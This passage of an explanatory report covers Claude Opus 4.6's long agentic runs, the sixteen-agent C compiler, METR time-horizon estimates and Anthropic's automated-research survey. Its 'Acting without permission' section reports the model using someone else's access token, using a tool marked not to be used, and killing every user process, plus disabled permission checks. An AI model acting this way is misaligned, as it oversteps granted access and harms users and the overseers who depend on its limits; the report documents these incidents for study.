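### "Without human intervention" and "from scratch"

Carlini wrote that the agents worked "without active human intervention". InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* collected reactions to this, including one user's objection that an engineer had to keep redesigning the tests and find a way round the kernel problem. Carlini's own account supports the objection, since he set the goals and some of the design, found test suites, watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Claude wrote the code without needing supervision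 in individual sessions, but Carlini, an expert, supervised the project. The $20,000 doesn't include his time, although he said the total was a fraction of what writing the compiler himself would have cost.

The claim that Claude wrote the compiler from scratch also needs qualifying. Carlini called the compiler a "clean-room implementation" because Claude had no internet access and used only Rust's standard library, but in software the term usually means that the programmers have never seen the code they are reproducing. Lattner thought that GCC and LLVM were clearly in the training data, and that Claude had in effect translated large parts of them into Rust. He noted that others had found files closely resembling existing ones.

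Some critics asked why anyone would pay $20,000 for code that was already in the model's training data. Lattner thought it ridiculous to object to learning from earlier compilers, since he had learned from GCC when he built his own. The training data surely helped a great deal, but it wasn't enough, since Opus 4.5 had presumably been trained on the same compilers and couldn't build one that compiled large programs. The project is therefore good evidence that Opus 4.6 could carry out a well-understood design over a long task, but it provides little evidence either way on whether the model could invent a new one.

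### Acting without permission

Long unattended runs also depend on how an agent handles obstacles. Anthropic reported in the system card that Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without asking. In one case from internal use, an employee asked it to submit a code change to GitHub, but the model wasn't logged in. It searched for an access token, found one it knew belonged to someone else, and used it. In another, it used an internal tool by setting a variable whose name included the words `DO_NOT_USE_FOR_SOMETHING_ELSE_OR_YOU_WILL_BE_FIRED`. In a third, it thought one of its processes was broken and shut down every process the user was running. Carlini saw something similar when an agent accidentally killed the loop running it.

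These incidents seem to have been uncommon. Opus 4.5 monitored about 10% of Opus 4.6's actions in Anthropic's internal coding work and found occasional similar cases but nothing worse. In a separate test of over a hundred coding scenarios, Opus 4.6 was more careful than Opus 4.5 about destructive commands. Anthropic found that better instructions reduced the problem in coding, and changed Claude Code accordingly.

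Carlini's loop turned off all permission requests, and he told readers to run it only inside a container. Agent teams in Claude Code carry a similar risk, because if the lead agent runs with permission checks turned off, all its teammates do too.

Carlini, who used to look for security holes in companies' products, was also uneasy about programmers releasing software they had never checked themselves. He wrote that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done. His own compiler, for example, passed 99% of most test suites but mistranslated 14 of 101 random programs.

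Mathematical proof can replace that trust, but only for the few programs with a precise enough specification. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that parallel agents took six weeks to move CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, into the proof language Lean. Separate agents first compared the translated definitions with the originals, since a proof about the wrong definition would be worthless. Other agents then rebuilt the proofs, working from a list of 4,908 items.

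### Later teams of agents

The approach has since produced software that people use. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5* reported that about 64 copies of Claude had rewritten Bun, a JavaScript tool, in 11 days, producing over a million lines of Rust for about $165,000. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, which suggests it was already running the new version of Bun.

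The Bun agents had trouble sharing files too. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes the developer, Jarred Sumner, on agents disrupting each other's work with git commands. Carlini had given each agent its own copy of the project, but Bun was too big for that, so Sumner banned those commands and ran 16 agents on each of four copies. Like Carlini, he had a strong set of tests, his with a million individual checks. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), he said he had spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output for problems.

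Controlled studies have been less encouraging. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's agent teams on 28 programming projects. The teams were the fastest method but produced worse code than agents working in sequence. The researchers' own system, which gave closely connected files to the same agent, raised the pass rate on one set of projects from 56.8% to 68.1% and was faster and cheaper than sequential work. How the work is divided seems to matter more than having a coordinator. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) reports no reliable gain from naming one, which fits Carlini's decision to do without.

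*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared single agents with agents that could delegate, mostly using OpenAI's Codex. On randomly chosen projects, delegation raised the test pass rate by only 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost. For the same money, a single agent did at least as well.

The gain was larger on hard projects, averaging 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol. But a one-sentence instruction telling a single agent to study a working copy of the program before starting gained 6.7 points and cost far less. A few projects account for much of that average, and the median gain was only 1.3 points. Lyu and colleagues also found that agents starting fresh on existing code made faster early progress than agents continuing a long session.

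Carlini's harness had both advantages, with GCC to compare against and a fresh session for every task. These may explain some of the compiler's success, and the sixteen agents may have mattered mainly for speed. Newer models also seem to need less help from a team. With GPT-6.1 Sol, which checks its own work for longer, the gain from delegation on the hard projects fell to 2.8 points.

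## The time-horizon estimate and the pace of progress

On 20 February 2026, fifteen days after the launch, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Opus 4.6 would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert about 14.5 hours. The figure for Opus 4.5 was about five hours. The compiler alone doesn't show how long a task Opus 4.6 could usually complete, because it was a single project built under an expert's supervision.

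### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR introduced this measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025). The estimate for Opus 4.6 took four steps:

1. METR assembled 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. A program can grade all of them.
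2. It paid skilled professionals to do the tasks against the clock, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it had no successful human attempt, a researcher estimated the time instead.
3. The model, running in a harness, attempted each task several times, typically six to eight. Each attempt either passed or failed, and reviewers checked suspicious runs for cheating.
4. METR fitted a curve of success against human time, and read off the task length at which the curve crossed 50%.

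The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length. The version that METR sets out can be rewritten as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β is the slope, which determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

METR's first published time horizons for Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50% success and about 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. If the probability of success on a task of length t is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon, these figures give β = ln 4 / ln(14.5/1.05), or about 0.53. The estimated probability of success on a four-hour task is then about 66%.

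The fitted curve has a shallow slope, so doubling the task length from 14.5 to 29 hours lowers the predicted success rate only from 50% to 41%. Slightly better or worse results on the long tasks can therefore change a model's estimated time horizon by many hours. METR measures this uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing its tasks and attempts at random and refitting the curve. For Opus 4.6, the 95% interval ran from roughly 6 to 98 hours.

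### What the number does not mean

The 14.5-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

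The human times also come from people new to the project, as a freelancer or new hire would be. An employee who knows the code would often be faster.

Companies can't safely hand a model every job shorter than its horizon. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR, pointed out that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks at each length, which is more than METR's whole suite contains. Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. Those for mathematics were similar, but those for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.

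METR also counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as a one-hour task. The C compiler is therefore hard to place on the scale, because the sixteen agents made progress largely by dividing it into small pieces.

### Why the estimate fell

On 3 March, METR lowered the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes. It had penalised steep slopes when fitting its curves (regularisation), which made every model's curve slightly too flat. A flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50%, so the mistake had raised the strongest models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's correction.

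The correction cut the headline estimate by two and a half hours and raised the 80% horizon slightly, to about 1 hour 10 minutes. The two corrected figures give a slope of about 0.60. Predictions for tasks of ordinary length barely changed, and the predicted chance of success on a four-hour task is still 66%.

Leaving out the public tasks lowered the estimate more. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five of its tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. For most models, the 50% horizon on private tasks alone is within 5–10% of the full-suite estimate. For Opus 4.6, it was 7 hours 11 minutes, 40% below the full-suite estimate.

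| Estimate for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| First published | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min |
| After the correction | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min |
| Corrected, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 51 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

RE-Bench accounts for almost all of the gap. On four of the five tasks, Opus 4.5 passed between 0% and 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100%. On one of the four, which involves training a small chat model by reinforcement learning, the pass rate rose from 0% to 100%.

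Four tasks out of 228 can matter this much because only 31 tasks in the suite take people eight hours or more. METR also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so a task in a family of 20 counts less than a quarter as much as a task on its own. Each RE-Bench task seems to be in its own family, so it would count in full.

Opus 4.6's high scores on the RE-Bench tasks were probably real. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. These tasks reward making something faster or better by repeated trial, and Opus 4.6 was also unusually good at that kind of work in Anthropic's tests. But the scores came from one kind of task, and they raised a time-horizon estimate that people read as covering software work in general.

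Part of Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon came from failures on easy tasks. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the fitted curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better.

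The human times are also uncertain. When METR released the enlarged suite in January, it said it had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. According to METR's later analysis, 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high than too low, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this gives the 7 hours 38 minutes in the table, though METR warned against relying on the exact figure.

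Some corrections would raise the estimates instead. METR ignores failed human attempts, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting them raises horizons by 28–47%. A failed attempt may show that a task takes longer than the successful times suggest, although METR has said that people often gave up for unrelated reasons.

A time horizon of seven to twelve hours therefore seems reasonable for Opus 4.6, but where it falls in that range greatly affects how its progress compares with the trend. METR found in January that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, which predicts a little over half a doubling in the 73 days between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Going from five hours to 7 hours 11 minutes is about half a doubling, so on the private tasks Opus 4.6 was roughly on trend. A rise to 12 hours would be one and a quarter doublings, more than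 twice the expected progress.

### A forecast that looked too low

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who had since joined METR, interpreted the evidence as showing faster progress. On 14 January, Cotra had predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead.

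Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally. The corrected 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and its lower end is close to the estimate for Opus 4.5. Cotra's argument relied more on how many long tasks Opus 4.6 could solve. Of the 19 software engineering tasks in METR's suite that METR estimated would take people longer than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time, and four reliably. It seemed implausible to Cotra that agents would still be failing half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

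The same count supports the critics' argument that the test could no longer tell strong models apart. A model better than Opus 4.6 had only a few tasks left to show it, and none of the tasks takes more than 30 hours, so the upper half of the interval describes tasks longer than any METR had. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned in April that the chart might soon be obsolete. Cotra agreed that the benchmark was nearly saturated. Saturation is consistent with fast progress, because models that improve quickly soon complete most of a fixed set of tasks.

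Cotra also doubted that the concept of a time horizon would remain useful for much longer. Debugging one failing test is hard to split up, but a month of software work can usually be divided into pieces, and a year's work nearly always can. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, other agents acting as managers might break projects of almost any size into tasks of that length. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

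### Two indices that disagreed

Composite indices, which combine many benchmarks into one number, suggested more modest progress. Opus 4.6 scored 156 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, only four points above Opus 4.5's 152 and behind GPT-5.2. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Opus 4.6 first on its own index.

Epoch AI set its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. At that pace, the four-point gain would take about 80 days, only a week more than the time between the new model's release and its predecessor's. The index therefore agrees quite well with METR's finding on private tasks that the new model was about on trend.

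A steady rise on Epoch AI's index corresponds to repeated doubling of METR's time horizon, so a few points on the index can correspond to several hours of time horizon. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares the index with the logarithm of METR's figure. Epoch AI found strong evidence on both measures that progress had sped up since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models.

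The rankings differ because the indices contain different tests. Opus 4.6 gained 31 points on ARC-AGI-2 and none on SWE-bench Verified, so its rank depends on which benchmarks an index includes and how it weights them. METR's tasks favour long agentic work, where Claude was strong, and METR estimated GPT-5.2's time horizon at about six and a half hours before the March correction. Even on those tasks, the two models' intervals overlapped. GPT-5.2 could be slightly ahead across many subjects while Opus 4.6 was ahead on long software tasks, but neither lead was large enough to show which model was better.

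### The staff survey

Anthropic measured the model's abilities for a different reason. Its safety policy required stronger protections for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, a threshold called AI R&D-4. Opus 4.6 scored at roughly the level at which Anthropic could no longer easily rule out this ability, and it passed most of the score thresholds on short tasks. On one task, an experimental harness more than doubled its result, which suggests that the standard setup understated what the model could do.

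Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its researchers' impressions of the model on long, complex work and on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold, even allowing for three months of improvements to its tools.

The survey was weaker than that result suggests. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), five of the 16 respondents had at first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It didn't follow up in the same way with the people who had given reassuring answers. One of the five never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 out of 15, with one missing.

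The lowest probability respondents could choose was "<50% chance", which covers someone who thought the risk was 45% as well as someone who thought it was zero. Respondents could also tell from the survey's title that it concerned the safety threshold, and one table of questions covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR still agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. By May, METR had its own test results, and the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating a risky field of science. A researcher's job requires much more than a two-in-three chance of completing a self-contained four-hour task. METR's more lasting objection was that Anthropic had looked only for full automation. If models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction, AI research could speed up dramatically.

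### The trend after Opus 4.6

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026 and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The first estimate for Opus 4.6 had been just below that limit, with most of its interval above it.

The replacement came on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours was too low, but her revised guess of over 100 looks too high. The comparison is rough because the tasks have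 changed.

Models lagged on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Horizons on companies' real work seem to be far shorter too. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google, and found the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long. This is a strong argument against using the chart to predict when AI will take over whole jobs, but a weaker one against the chart itself, because METR had long warned that its tasks were cleaner than real work, and Naam's comparison used converted index scores rather than METR's own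 measurements.

METR also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It had access to internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Its main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the central estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

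METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The public models alone are weaker evidence of acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledged that they could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos Preview with no other change of pace, but said the unreleased models rule this out.

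Opus 4.6 falls within the faster period, but METR thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, when Anthropic would have been developing the model. The evidence is stronger for its successors. In a separate review published the same day, METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July 2026 models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.
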